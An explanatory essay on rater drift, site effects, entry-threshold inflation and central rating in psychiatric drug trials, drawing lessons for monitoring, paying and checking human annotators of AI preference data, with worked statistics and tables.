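Baldwin and colleagues' own evidence comes from a conference poster about a 26-week schizophrenia trial. Twenty-seven certified raters, all with at least two years of relevant experience, sent outside experts their paperwork from each patient's first visits. The experts emailed back a list of errors. Raters made an estimated 4.0 errors per visit before their first feedback and 1.2 afterwards.

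The trial had no control group, as the poster acknowledges, so the raters might have improved without feedback. The typical rater had one visit before feedback and five after it, so "before feedback" mostly meant the rater's first visit in an unfamiliar trial. The statistical model adjusted for the number of visits, but few raters had several visits before feedback, which limited that adjustment. The count also included missing notes and skipped procedures, which a rater can fix without becoming a better judge of symptoms. All the authors worked for Worldwide Clinical Trials, the company whose experts gave the feedback.

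Sapko, Kolesar and colleagues (2024), in *Quality Assurance of Depression Ratings in Psychiatric Clinical Trials*, tried a faster and more thorough version. Raters at 12 sites recorded every MADRS interview. Within 24 to 48 hours, a reviewer listened to the recording and scored it without seeing the rater's score. If the two scores differed by four points or more, the reviewer contacted the rater to discuss the interview. At the first visit they analysed, 51 of 58 pairs of scores were within three points of each other, and at the last visit all 42 pairs were.

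This trial had no control group either, and all four authors worked for its sponsor, NRx Pharmaceuticals. The raters may have moved towards the right score or only towards the reviewers' habits. The first of these visits was also the baseline visit, when raters may be tempted to score patients as sicker than they are. Still, 23 raters showed no sign of drifting from the reviewers while someone was checking every interview.

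Most trials can't afford to check everything, and they use different schedules:

- Peters, Hardy and colleagues (2022), in *Multisite randomised controlled trial of trauma-focused cognitive behaviour therapy for psychosis*, planned for assessors to rate the same cases until they agreed more than 80% of the time, and to repeat this every four to six months.
- In *The impact of Duration of Untreated Psychosis on functioning*, raters repeated their reliability exercise after every 20 new patients at a site.
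- *Using Single-Case Experimental Design to Evaluate Whole-Body Dynamic Seating* describes a plan to test raters on their original training videos at the end of the trial.

Counting cases suits preference annotation better than counting months, because one annotator may judge 50 pairs in a month and another 5,000. A test at the end comes too late to prevent drift, but researchers can use it to decide whether to trust the earlier ratings.

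Even a small check can catch drift. *Good role models?*, a study of how parents brush their teeth, required observers to reach an ICC of at least 0.9 before coding videos. A second observer later coded ten randomly chosen videos for each part of the task, which revealed that one certified observer had drifted.

### What trials report, and automatic checks

Like the antidepressant trials described earlier, trials of antipsychotic drugs seldom report how reliable their raters were, so readers can't tell whether those raters drifted. *The importance of inter-rater reliability in psychopharmacological trials* (Berendsen, Van and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 207 antipsychotic trials and found that only 11.2% reported a reliability coefficient and 34.8% mentioned rater training. For antidepressant trials, it found that 4.5% reported a coefficient, down from 19% in an earlier review.

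Sponsors can also search for suspicious ratings without having anyone rate a case again. In *Consistency checks to improve measurement with the Hamilton Rating Scale for Depression*, Rabinowitz, Williams and colleagues (2022) worked with an expert group to write rules that flag inconsistent combinations of HAM-D scores. An invented example is a patient with no depressed mood but the highest possible score for guilt. They applied the rules to 95,468 completed HAM-Ds from 32 antidepressant trials. Almost 30% had at least one logical inconsistency, and 7% had one serious enough to need a thorough review.

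Some flagged scores will be correct, because some patients have unusual symptoms. The rules can't detect a rater who slowly becomes one point more lenient on every item, since those scores stay consistent with each other. When one rater's scores are flagged more often than before, that is a reason to give that rater some anchor items.

Developers could write similar rules for preference data. NVIDIA's annotators both score each response and compare the two, so software could flag anyone who scores response A higher for helpfulness but prefers B. Another rule could flag an annotator who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

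### Drift among annotators

The evidence on annotators comes mostly from simpler tasks than comparing chatbot responses. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, had three students label 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or unclear. The students' agreement, measured by kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first full batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets all three labelled within a minute of each other and 0.65 for tweets they labelled more than a day apart.

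Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who work at the same time share a context and interpret unclear cases in the same way. But other conditions changed along with the timing. The students finished the early batches within days and spread the last one over a month, near the end of the semester, when they were probably busier and more tired. Three students who label the same tweet within the same minute may also be sitting together, and they could discuss it even though the software hid their labels from each other.

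The paper also treats longer runs of the same label as a sign of fatigue. The students' average run grew from 1.4 or 1.5 labels to between 1.7 and 1.9. A change in the mix of tweets could have had the same effect. If three labels come in random order, the average run is 1.5 when they are equally common and about 1.8 when they make up 55%, 35% and 10% of the tweets.

Agreement didn't depend on a tweet's length or on how clearly software recognised it as Setswana, but these are rough measures of difficulty. Because no tweets were repeated across batches, nobody can tell how much of the decline was drift. The paper recommends fixed calibration items for future projects.

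Raters' accuracy can also change within a single session. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) re-analysed data from 2,571 online workers who had each sorted 200 small pictures into categories such as "cat" and "truck". The workers averaged 94.9% accuracy, but for 18 of them accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points in the second half. One was nearly perfect for about 120 pictures and then became far less accurate. Another dropped to about 15% accuracy for around 20 pictures and then recovered.

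The 18 workers whose accuracy fell this much were under 1% of the total, but luck alone would produce only about one such drop if everyone had a steady accuracy of 95%. Mou and colleagues don't say how many workers improved by as much. Comparing two long chatbot responses takes far more effort than recognising a truck, so preference annotators may tire sooner. Nine of the 18 passed the task's ten attention checks, which suggests that developers need more than a few easy test items to notice a decline.

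Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider a slower change, in which distressing work may alter what annotators prefer. In one of their illustrations, a fifth of the labels come from people whose altered state makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose a validating answer. The overall preference for that answer rises by three points, however many labels the developer collects. Starting from an even split, this would give the validating answer a lead of about 0.12 in the reward model's score.

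They propose looking for changes within a session and for changes that many annotators show at once, then checking whether new instructions or [a new version of the chatbot](#) could explain them. If the apparent drift disappears after accounting for these explanations, their hypothesis becomes less likely. The test needs timestamps and preferably annotator identities, which public datasets often lack. Anchor items would help only if some involved distress, because an annotator whose taste in sympathetic replies has changed may still judge coding answers the same way.

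### How many anchor items?

Suppose an annotator passed certification with a true agreement rate of 90% on clear anchor items, and the rate has since fallen to 80%. The developer raises an alarm if the observed rate is more than two standard errors below 90%. With n anchor items, the limit is:

0.90 − 2 × √(0.90 × 0.10 / n)

For 50 items, the standard error is 4.2 percentage points and the limit is 81.5%, so the alarm goes off at 40 or fewer matching answers. An annotator whose true rate has fallen to 80% will average 40 matching answers, so the developer will catch the fall only slightly more than half the time.

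| Anchor items | Alarm at or below | Chance of catching a fall to 80% | Chance of catching a fall to 85% | False alarm if still at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 32% | 18% | 7% |
| 50 | 40 | 56% | 21% | 2% |
| 100 | 83 | 81% | 33% | 2% |
| 200 | 171 | 98% | 61% | 3% |

A fall in accuracy from 90% to 80% doubles the annotator's error rate, yet a developer who checks 50 items will miss it 44% of the time. If the annotator stays at 80%, a second independent set of 50 items raises the chance of at least one alarm to 80%. But an annotator who never changes and takes a 50-item check every month has about a one-in-four chance of a false alarm within a year. An alarm should therefore lead to a second check or a conversation before anyone loses their job.

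If 5% of the work consists of anchor items, an annotator has to judge 1,000 pairs to complete 50 of them and 4,000 to complete 200. That is realistic for someone who works on a project for months, but not for most HelpSteer3-Preference annotators, who averaged 20 to 30 labels each and would have seen about one anchor item.

A project like that can still monitor its annotators as a group. One anchor item from each of 6,400 annotators would give a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points at a 90% agreement rate. The developer would notice even a small shift that everyone shared, but could not tell which individuals had drifted.

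The example assumes that the anchor items have right answers. An annotator who starts to prefer long responses may still get all the clear items right and change only on close pairs. The developer should include some close pairs and record which response annotators choose. If the same annotators choose the longer response 50% of the time in March and 65% in June, their standard has moved, even if neither choice is wrong.

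*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) suggests comparing annotators with their own earlier answers, since a careful annotator may have different preferences from an expert. In the paper's model, an annotator either judges a pair carefully or picks at random. Suppose careful annotators agree with an expert on 75% of pairs and repeat their own earlier choice on 90% (both figures are invented). If an annotator starts picking at random on a fifth of pairs, agreement with the expert falls by five percentage points, to 70%, while agreement with their own earlier answers falls by eight, to 82%.

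The bigger drop, from a higher starting point, is easier to detect, requiring roughly a fifth as many test items. But self-comparison can miss a constant bias. An annotator who has always preferred the response on the left will look perfectly consistent unless the developer swaps the positions.

### Labels collected before anyone noticed

An alarm in June does not show when the drift began. If the annotator passed a check in April, the labels made since then are the most doubtful, but a check with only 50 anchor items could easily have missed a problem.

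A trial sponsor can't repeat an interview from an earlier visit, because the patient's condition may have changed. Berendsen and colleagues advise recording interviews so that someone can rescore them, correct unreliable ratings and retrain the rater. The person who rescores them shouldn't know which patients received the drug. Without recordings, the sponsor has to rely on comparison with the placebo group, which cancels most of the drift because it affects both groups about equally. Some extra random error remains if only some raters drifted.

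Preference data has no placebo group, but developers can get similar protection by shuffling the order in which annotators judge pairs. If annotators judge all the coding pairs in March and all the medical pairs in June, drift will look like a difference between coding and medicine. Shuffling the pairs makes drift affect both subjects about equally. But it doesn't remove drift from the reward model. If annotators increasingly prefer long responses, the model will still score those responses higher on every subject.

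Developers have a big advantage over trial sponsors because the responses haven't changed since May. They can give a random sample of the doubtful pairs to other annotators, or to the same person after retraining, and compare the new labels with the old ones.

If the mistakes go in no particular direction, throwing the labels away is wasteful. By the flip formula, a label with a 20% chance of being wrong carries about 56% as much information as one with a 10% chance, so discarding 1,000 of them loses as much information as discarding about 560 labels of the earlier quality. This fits Stiennon and colleagues' finding that leaving out their least reliable workers did not improve the reward model.

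If raters drift mostly towards favouring longer or more flattering responses, extra labels from the same period won't cancel out the drift. The developer should relabel the affected pairs or leave them out. If the developer has already trained a reward model on those pairs, they can train another without them and see which kinds of response score lower.

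## Why do ratings differ between sites, and does auditing or centralising them help?

Raters who never drift can still give different scores because they work in different places. A site effect is a difference in ratings that comes from where they were collected or which organisation collected them. Trial sites recruit different kinds of patients, and their raters develop local habits. Sites also earn money by enrolling patients, and their own staff usually judge whether each patient is ill enough to enter.

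*Placebo effects in randomized trials of pharmacological and neurostimulation interventions*, a review of earlier reviews, includes an analysis of 112 depression trials. Patients on placebo were 41% more likely to respond in trials with several sites than in trials with one. Trials with several sites probably differ in other ways too, so ratings may explain only part of this gap.

### How an entry threshold raises first scores

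Suppose a trial admits patients with a HAM-D total of at least 22, and a patient's true score is 18. The rater is unsure about four items and gives the higher score on each, so the patient enters with a 22. At the next visit, the total no longer affects eligibility, and the rater records an 18. The patient appears to have improved by four points, although their depression has not changed. If the patient is taking a placebo, this looks like a placebo response. Raters may inflate scores deliberately or without realising it, according to *Innovations in Clinical Research Design and Conduct in Psychiatry*.

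Inflation also makes it easier for a patient to count as a responder, which usually means that their score has at least halved. If this patient's score later falls to 11, the record shows a 50% improvement from 22, but the true improvement from 18 is 39%.

The false improvement affects both groups equally, so it cancels out of the difference between the drug and placebo. But the drug's effect is still harder to detect if the drug helps milder patients less. Suppose it lowers scores by 3 points in patients who truly meet the threshold and by 1 point in those who don't. If 35% of patients don't meet it, the average benefit falls to 2.3 points, and the trial needs about 70% more patients to detect it.

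Patients' first scores can be too high even when every rater is honest. An applicant whose rater errs upwards is more likely to be admitted to the trial than one whose rater errs downwards, so the admitted patients' scores are too high on average. At the next visit the raters make new errors, which average out to about zero, and the scores fall. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. *Considerations for Issues of Regression to the Mean and Contextual Effects*, which is about pain trials, adds that people may volunteer when their symptoms are unusually bad, and that a higher entry threshold makes the problem worse.

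The table shows the size of the effect for invented applicants whose true HAM-D totals average 20, with a standard deviation of 4. The raters are honest, and their errors have a standard deviation of 3.

| Entry threshold | Average recorded score at entry | Average true score | Fall at the next visit if nobody changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 22.8 | 21.8 | 1.0 |
| 22 | 25.3 | 23.4 | 1.9 |
| 25 | 27.6 | 24.9 | 2.7 |

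### Inflation or chance?

Inflation is hard to tell from regression to the mean using only the sites' own scores. Kott, zu Eulenburg and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Baseline MADRS Distributions by Inclusionary Scale Use in Major Depression Studies*, analysed 7,034 first MADRS scores from 20 trials, of which 14 required a minimum MADRS score for entry and 6 required a minimum HAM-D score. First MADRS scores were 2.6 points higher in the trials that used the MADRS for entry, after adjusting for how strict each threshold was.

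Kott and colleagues see this as a sign that raters who know the threshold inflate their scores. But some of the gap would appear even if every rater scored honestly. When entry depends on the MADRS, patients who are mistakenly rated too high on it are more likely to get in. When entry depends on the HAM-D, errors on the MADRS have much less effect on who gets in. If scores on the two scales correlate at 0.8, applicants' MADRS totals have a standard deviation of 7, and a third of applicants get in, selection alone would create a gap of about 1.5 points.

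Roy, Iraheta and colleagues (2023), in *How do threshold MADRS eligibility criteria influence MADRS scoring?*, compared three trials that rated patients twice before treatment, at screening and at baseline.

| When patients needed a minimum MADRS score | Average at screening | Average at baseline |
|---|---|---|
| At screening only | 34.11 | 32.85 |
| At both visits | 31.62 | 31.68 |
| At neither visit | 32.20 | 32.42 |

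Scores fell only in the trial that required a minimum score at screening but not afterwards. Roy and colleagues suggest that some raters or patients report the severity that the trial requires. Regression to the mean would also produce this pattern. A minimum at screening admits some patients whose scores are too high by chance, and those scores fall by baseline. A second minimum at baseline excludes patients whose scores have dropped below it, so the average stays level. A trial with no minimum does not select for high scores, so its average would not fall either.

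Comparing two scales from the same visit can also help detect inflated scores. In a Japanese trial of the antidepressant esketamine, patients needed a MADRS score of at least 28 to take part. *Efficacy and safety of fixed doses of intranasal Esketamine* reports that 32 of the 202 patients were rated less severely ill overall than their MADRS scores suggested. This is consistent with inflated MADRS scores, but two scales will also disagree about some patients by chance.

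The better test is to have someone who doesn't know the threshold interview the same patient at the same visit.

### Central raters

A central rater works outside the trial sites and interviews patients by video or telephone, usually without knowing which visit it is or what score the patient needs to enter the trial. Central raters gain nothing when a site enrols another patient. Using them also means training fewer raters. *The use of videoconferencing with patients with psychosis* estimates that eight to ten could replace the 60 to 75 raters in a typical 30-site trial.

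*Site versus centralized raters in a clinical depression trial* (Kobak, Leuchter and colleagues, 2010) compared site and central raters in a trial with two centres. A site rater and a central rater separately interviewed each patient at baseline, one week later and at the end of the trial, without seeing each other's scores. Patients needed a HAM-D total above 17 from the site rater to enter the trial.

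Thirty-five percent of the patients whom site raters scored above the threshold fell below it on central raters' scores. Patients on placebo improved by an average of 7.52 points according to site raters and 3.18 according to central raters. The placebo response rate was 28% on site raters' scores and 14% on central raters' scores.

Inflation doesn't explain all of the 35% figure. In the invented example above, with a threshold of 18, a second honest rater would put about 20% of the admitted patients below it by chance. But site raters in the real trial also gave higher scores one week after baseline, when patients no longer had to qualify. Random errors at entry would have disappeared by then. The site raters may have rated severity higher in general, or stayed close to their own earlier scores.

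By the end of the trial, the two sets of scores no longer differed significantly. They also didn't differ significantly among the patients whom both raters had judged eligible. The smaller placebo change therefore seems to have come largely from which patients entered the trial, so a sponsor might get most of the benefit by using central raters only at entry. The evidence isn't conclusive, because requiring two high scores also balances out the raters' chance errors.

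An anxiety trial produced similar results. Central raters would have excluded 63 of the 122 patients the sites admitted, and recorded an average placebo improvement of 5.9 points, compared with the site raters' 9.3. But neither set of ratings showed a significant difference between the drug and placebo. A smaller placebo improvement helps a sponsor only if the improvement on the drug doesn't shrink as well.

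### Do better interviews reveal a drug's effect?

Some site interviews are poor. Engelhardt, Feiger and colleagues (2006), in *Rating the raters*, had an expert review 104 taped HAM-D interviews from two trials. Raters finished 39% of them in ten minutes or less, and the expert judged most interviews fair or unsatisfactory on most measures of quality.

The most striking evidence that this matters comes from a 20-site trial of paroxetine, an established antidepressant, described in a 2005 letter to a psychiatry journal. Outside reviewers graded a random quarter of the taped baseline interviews on whether the rater followed the interview guide, asked good follow-up questions, cleared up ambiguous answers and avoided leading questions.

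| Baseline interview | Patients | Improvement on paroxetine | Improvement on placebo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good or excellent | 22 | 11.61 | 4.78 | 6.83 |
| Fair or unsatisfactory | 34 | 7.56 | 10.44 | −2.88 |
| Whole trial | 216 | 9.72 | 9.22 | 0.50 |

Paroxetine did significantly better than placebo only among the patients with good interviews, and the gap between the two subgroups was statistically significant (p < 0.02). But 22 patients is a very small sample, and the analysis came after the trial had failed overall. The negative result in the second row is also suspicious. Poor interviews should hide a drug's effect by adding error, but there is no obvious reason they would make placebo look better than the drug. Chance probably exaggerated the difference in both directions.

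A later comparison had the opposite result. *Magnitude of change with antidepressants and placebo in antidepressant clinical trials* (Khan, Faucett and Brown, 2014) looked at 148 patients from four trials at one research centre. In two trials, raters followed a structured interview guide, recorded the interviews and received outside appraisals of their technique. In the other two, the same raters used traditional, looser interviews.

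| Interviews | Minimum MADRS score | Average improvement on antidepressant | Average improvement on placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured, taped and appraised | 30 | 13.5 | 11.5 |
| Traditional | 26 | 13.7 | 5.4 |

The antidepressants clearly beat placebo in the traditional trials (p < 0.001) but not in the others (p = 0.48). One rater told Khan and colleagues that being monitored drew her attention from the patient to the form, and a patient said, "I feel like big brother is watching".

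The higher entry threshold in the taped trials is an obvious alternative explanation, since it would increase regression to the mean. Khan and colleagues adjusted for patients' first scores, but this can't fully correct for a difference in how the trials selected patients. The estimated gap in placebo improvement is also imprecise, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.5 to 12 points. The paper presents its result as confirming a hypothesis, but that hypothesis came from an earlier study that included the same four trials.

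*A comparative analysis between site-based and centralized ratings and patient self-ratings* (Targum, Wedel and colleagues, 2013) offers a fairer comparison, because site and central raters assessed the same patients in one trial. The site ratings showed that a combination of buspirone and melatonin beat placebo (p = 0.030), but the central ratings did not (p = 0.124). Although these p-values fall on either side of 0.05, that doesn't show that the two methods differ. The patients' own ratings showed that the combination was better than buspirone alone (p = 0.030), which neither group of raters detected. Some disagreement is to be expected with three methods and several comparisons.

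Before treatment, patients in this trial rated themselves as significantly more depressed than the central raters did, and by the end they rated themselves as significantly less depressed. Some may have overstated their symptoms to get into the trial, a problem central raters can't solve because patients could overstate their symptoms to them too.

Khan and colleagues also describe a trial that Oren and colleagues presented in 2008, in which central raters found no significant difference between placebo and escitalopram, an established antidepressant. They scored patients on the experimental drug significantly worse than those on placebo. The trial had no site ratings for comparison, so we can't tell whether site raters would have done better. Trials of effective antidepressants often fail, and *Innovations in Clinical Research Design and Conduct in Psychiatry* puts the failure rate for approved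 drugs at more than half.

The Oren trial used a different central rater at each of a patient's visits so that earlier scores wouldn't influence the ratings. This may have made the drug's effect harder to detect, because a rater's constant harshness cancels out of the change in a patient's score only if the same rater does both ratings. Suppose raters' harshness has a standard deviation of 2 points and patients' changes have a standard deviation of 8. Using different raters then raises the variance of the changes from 64 to 72, so the trial needs about 12% more patients.

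### Who did the research

Many of the researchers had a commercial interest in the results. Kobak worked for MedAvante, which sold central ratings, and MedAvante staff also worked on the anxiety study. Targum worked for Clintara, which sold a competing service that checks recordings of site interviews. Khan worked at the research centre whose raters were under review.

Signant Health employed all of Roy's co-authors, and Kott disclosed that it also employed four of the six people who wrote the 2026 comparison. In its brochure *Central Ratings & Review*, the company advertises a network of more than 800 expert raters.

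The results broadly match these interests. They may still be right, but that is a good reason to look at evidence from people who weren't selling ratings. Cochrane's *Comparison of central adjudication of outcomes and onsite outcome assessment* combined 47 trials with 275,078 patients, in which both site staff and a central committee judged whether patients had suffered a particular medical event. The two sets of judgments gave the same average treatment effect, with a ratio of 1.00 (95% interval 0.97 to 1.04).

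Cochrane's result may not apply to depression ratings, because the committees reviewed records of events instead of interviewing patients about their mood. But it is consistent with how random and shared errors affect trial results. *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?* (Godolphin, Bath and Montgomery, 2022) found that central review would not have changed the result of any stroke trial it examined. In the paper's simulations, random mistakes had to affect about 65% of events in one large trial before central review mattered. When the mistakes favoured one treatment, misclassifying 2% to 6% of patients was enough.

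Site staff are most likely to favour one treatment when they know who is getting it. *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* found that site investigators in unblinded cancer trials slightly overstated how well drugs delayed the disease's progress, compared with central reviewers (ratio 0.95, 95% interval 0.91 to 0.98). It found no such gap in judgements of whether tumours had shrunk.

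A sponsor therefore has the strongest case for central raters when side effects reveal who is taking the drug, or when sites have a reason to inflate scores at entry. There is only weak evidence that central raters make an ordinary depression trial better at detecting a drug's effect. They also cost money. In stroke trials, Godolphin and colleagues estimated that each outcome corrected by a central committee cost about £2,300 on average. Some alternatives are cheaper, such as using one scale for entry and another for the results, or hiding the entry threshold from the sites.

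### Checking the sites' own recordings

Sponsors can also have the sites conduct the interviews and outsiders score the recordings. *Audio-digital recordings for surveillance in clinical trials of major depressive disorder* (Targum and Catania, 2019) compared 3,736 pairs of MADRS scores from five trials. The outsiders didn't know the site, the visit or the original score.

The two scores differed by more than six points in 6.7% of interviews. The site raters' scores were higher than the outsider's by 0.96 points at screening and 0.22 points at baseline. This is much less inflation than Kobak's results suggest, perhaps because raters are more careful when they know someone will listen. But the outsider hears only what the patient told the site rater, including any exaggeration.

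Trainers telephoned the raters whose scores were often far from the outsiders'. Nearly all of them scored closer to the outsiders afterwards, and the sponsors removed raters in three cases. Like other studies of feedback during a trial, this one had no control group.

Site raters scored mild cases lower than the outsiders did and severe cases higher, by 2.75 points for totals of 40 or more. Targum and Catania suggest that a live interview may convey something that a recording doesn't. Much of the pattern is probably regression to the mean, because Targum and Catania grouped the interviews by the site raters' scores. Interviews with very high site scores will include more upward errors, which the outsiders won't repeat. At the overall ICC of 0.947, this would produce gaps of up to about a point, so it doesn't fully explain the 2.75-point gap.

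### Does a site's experience matter?

Three trials of balovaptan, an experimental drug for social difficulties in autism, offer some evidence on which sites have large placebo responses. Their main measure was the Vineland scale, which raters complete by interviewing a caregiver about the participant's everyday communication and social skills. Higher scores are better.

For the largest trial, *Large multicenter randomized trials in autism* (Jacob, Anagnostou and colleagues, 2022) compared sites that had already worked on another balovaptan trial with sites that hadn't.

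| Sites | Patients | Improvement on balovaptan | Improvement on placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had worked on a balovaptan trial | 89 | 5.65 | 5.07 |
| Had not | 92 | 3.38 | 7.43 |

All raters received the same central training, and those who performed poorly got extra sessions. So if experience does matter, certification and training didn't make up for the lack of it. But the 2.36-point gap in placebo improvement could easily be due to chance. Its 95% interval runs from about −3 to 7, assuming half of each group took placebo.

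The sites also recruited different people. Patients who volunteered through a website improved by 10.9 points on placebo, compared with 4.5 for patients the sites already knew. Only private research centres recruited through the web, so a large placebo response at a private centre may be due more to its volunteers' hopes than to its raters' skill.

*Predictors of placebo response in three large clinical trials* (Tobe, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) pooled the three trials. Being at a commercial site predicted a larger placebo response on the Vineland, and being at a European rather than an American site predicted a smaller one. There were no important predictors on a second scale, which records a clinician's overall impression. If poor rating were the main cause of the larger response at commercial sites, it would probably have affected the second scale too.

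Geography seems to matter in schizophrenia trials too. A workshop summary from NIMH, the US National Institute of Mental Health, describes 32 trials over 24 years in which the placebo response rose while the drug response stayed about the same. The trend was strongest in North America. Again, the patients may have changed as well as the ratings.

### Vendors and platforms as sites

For preference data, the closest equivalents of trial sites are the companies and online platforms that supply annotators. Annotators' countries and pay schemes can also affect ratings. A data company that loses money when a developer rejects a batch is under much the same pressure as a site that needs to enrol patients. If the developer accepts only batches with at least 75% agreement, the company could train its annotators better, but it could also tell them which answer the developer usually prefers.

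Published datasets recruit people from quite different sources. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes two that aimed to include a wider range of people. PRISM, from the University of Oxford, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Meta's Community Alignment recruited about 15,000 people in five countries through the polling company YouGov. Such platforms reach only some countries, so a sample from many places can still leave out most of the world.

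Few measurements isolate the effect of a platform. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines whether people choose the more agreeable response in three datasets: Community Alignment, Anthropic's early data and Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots. In the English part of Community Alignment, people showed almost no preference for agreement. They chose the more agreeable response in 16.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 15.7%, and the two were equally agreeable in the rest.

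The paper ran this English-only check because the other two datasets are almost entirely in English. The result was much the same as for all languages together, so the mix of languages doesn't explain the lack of a preference. But the three datasets also contain different requests and responses. If visitors to Chatbot Arena choose agreeable responses more often than YouGov's participants do, the difference could come from the visitors or from the responses they saw.

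NVIDIA had the same difficulty when Scale AI's annotators gave stronger judgments than Translated's, because the two companies had judged different material.

### Separating a vendor effect from a difference in tasks

If a developer wants to know why vendor X's annotators choose the longer response more often than vendor Y's, the simplest approach is to send some of the same pairs to every vendor.

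| Pairs | Vendor X chooses the longer response | Vendor Y chooses the longer response | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each vendor's own pairs | 62% | 50% | 12 points |
| Pairs that both vendors judged | 58% | 52% | 6 points |

The vendors rated the same shared pairs, so the six-point gap on those pairs must come from the vendors or from chance. If the shared pairs are typical, the other six points come from differences between the vendors' own pairs.

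If the two vendors disagree on 30% of 500 shared pairs and the labels are independent, the standard error of the gap is about 2.4 points, so a six-point gap is unlikely to be chance. But labels from the same person may not be independent. If each vendor assigns the pairs to only 20 people, whose individual rates of choosing the longer response have a standard deviation of 10 points, the choice of people adds a standard error of about 3.2 points. More labels from the same people won't reduce this error, so the developer needs to spread the shared pairs over more annotators.

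The vendors shouldn't know which pairs are shared, or they may give them to their best annotators. All vendors should receive the same instructions and judge the pairs in the same weeks, since annotators' standards can drift. Comparisons across languages are harder, because annotators who read only English can't judge a Korean pair, and translating it may change which response sounds better. Bilingual annotators could judge both versions.

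According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), at least ten people judged each of 2,582 requests in Community Alignment. Annotators also explained their choice for 44% of comparisons in the dataset, which could help show why two groups disagree. But all the annotators came through YouGov, so comparing their ratings can't show how they differ from another company's annotators.

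Random assignment also helps, just as shuffling pairs over time protects against drift. If the developer randomly divides each kind of pair between the vendors, their average results are comparable even without shared pairs. Shared pairs also show exactly where the vendors disagree.

Neither method reveals which vendor is right, because the gap may only reflect a difference in taste.

### Paying annotators for careful work

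A developer can't see how carefully annotators judge each pair, so an annotator paid a fixed amount per label can earn more by rushing. Liu and colleagues extend their model of careful and random choices to this problem. Judging carefully takes effort, so once annotators know how the pay works, they decide what share of pairs, η, to judge carefully.

The developer first needs a way to estimate η. If an expert judges the same pairs, the model gives the chance that the annotator and expert agree as:

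(1 + cη) / 2

Here c depends on how strongly careful people favour one response in each pair. If 95% of them, including experts, would prefer the same response, c is 0.81. If only 70% would, c is 0.16, and even a perfectly careful annotator will agree with the expert 58% of the time.

The table compares expert checks with self-comparison, in which annotators judge some pairs twice. Each method is used to tell an annotator who is careful on all pairs from one who is careful on 80% of them. The table assumes that careful annotators change their answers 10% of the time. The last column gives the approximate number of test items needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% chance of a false alarm.

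| Check | Matches if always careful | Matches if careful on 80% | Test items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, 95–5 pairs | 90.5% | 82.4% | 100 |
| Expert, 70–30 pairs | 58.0% | 56.4% | 5,900 |
| Repeated pairs | 90.0% | 82.0% | 100 |

Liu and colleagues found the same problem in real datasets. In three of the four they examined, where most pairs were close, a developer would need at least 100 to 500 expert checks per annotator, even under ideal conditions. If an annotator labels 1,000 pairs a week, the developer might as well pay the expert to label them instead.

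Checking annotators by repeating pairs works well only if people have settled tastes. If a 70–30 split arises because 70% of people always prefer A, careful annotators will repeat their earlier answers. But if it arises because each person is torn and chooses A 70% of the time, careful annotators will match their own earlier answers only 58% of the time, and repeating pairs will be no better a check than comparing annotators with an expert.

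The second part of the model concerns pay. Under a bonus contract, annotators get a fixed bonus if enough of their test answers match. Under a linear contract, pay rises steadily with each match. Liu and colleagues calculate how far each contract leaves the developer from an ideal world in which care is directly visible. With n test items, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to:

- 1 / √(n log n) for a bonus contract
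- 1 / n for a linear contract

Increasing the test items from 100 to 400 therefore cuts the shortfall to about 44% of its original size with a bonus and to 25% with linear pay. No other contract improves faster than the linear one. This assumes that annotators can choose any level of care. Earlier work found that bonuses do better when people choose among a few fixed levels, such as careful and careless. The formulas give only rates of improvement, so a bonus could still be better when there are few test items.

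Paying annotators for consistency gives careless ones a reason to follow a simple rule rather than pick at random. Someone who always chooses the longer response will match their earlier answers perfectly, even if the developer swaps the positions, and will earn full pay without reading either one. Paying for agreement with an expert instead gives annotators a reason to guess what the expert likes.

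*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) studies a related scheme that uses questions with known answers. The answers depend less on taste, but the questions reward care only if annotators can't recognise them.

Annotators can also paste each pair into a chatbot and copy its choice. If many of a vendor's annotators use the same chatbot, they will agree closely, and the vendor may look like the best available. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) tests a method for finding unreliable annotators without knowing the right answers, partly on preference data where each person had judged about 180 questions. The unreliable annotators were simulated, and real ones may be harder to catch, for example if they copy the chatbot only on difficult pairs.

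### Choosing pairs is like choosing patients

Developers rarely train on every pair they could collect, because they choose which responses to show annotators and often discard pairs that cause too much disagreement. Like an entry threshold, these choices affect the results before training starts.

Suppose annotators split 50–50 on half of a developer's response pairs, and 90% of them prefer the same response on the other half. Three annotators judge each pair, and the developer keeps only the pairs on which all three agree. About 26% of the remaining pairs are ones on which annotators split evenly, and the three agreed by luck. A new annotator would match the recorded choice on only about 80% of the remaining pairs.

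The fall happens without anyone becoming less careful, just as scores fall after a trial selects patients with high first scores. A developer who hired a new vendor for the second round could easily conclude that the vendor was worse. The reward model also learns from the even pairs as if everyone preferred one response, although that preference arose by chance.

Even before rating begins, the choice of responses limits which preferences annotators can show. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* argues that chatbots tend to give similar responses to the same request, so annotators may never see the kind they would like best. If both responses to a medical question are cautious, no annotator can show a preference for directness. For Community Alignment, Meta deliberately generated varied responses, and the paper reports that this makes it easier to learn different people's preferences.

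A developer can limit the damage from filtering by separating selection from measurement, as trial sponsors do when they use the HAM-D for entry and the MADRS for the results. One group of annotators can decide which pairs to keep, and a second group can label those pairs for training without seeing the first group's choices. In the example, the second group would split evenly on pairs whose responses were equally good, and the reward model would learn to score them equally.

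## What does screening for agreement do when there is no right answer?

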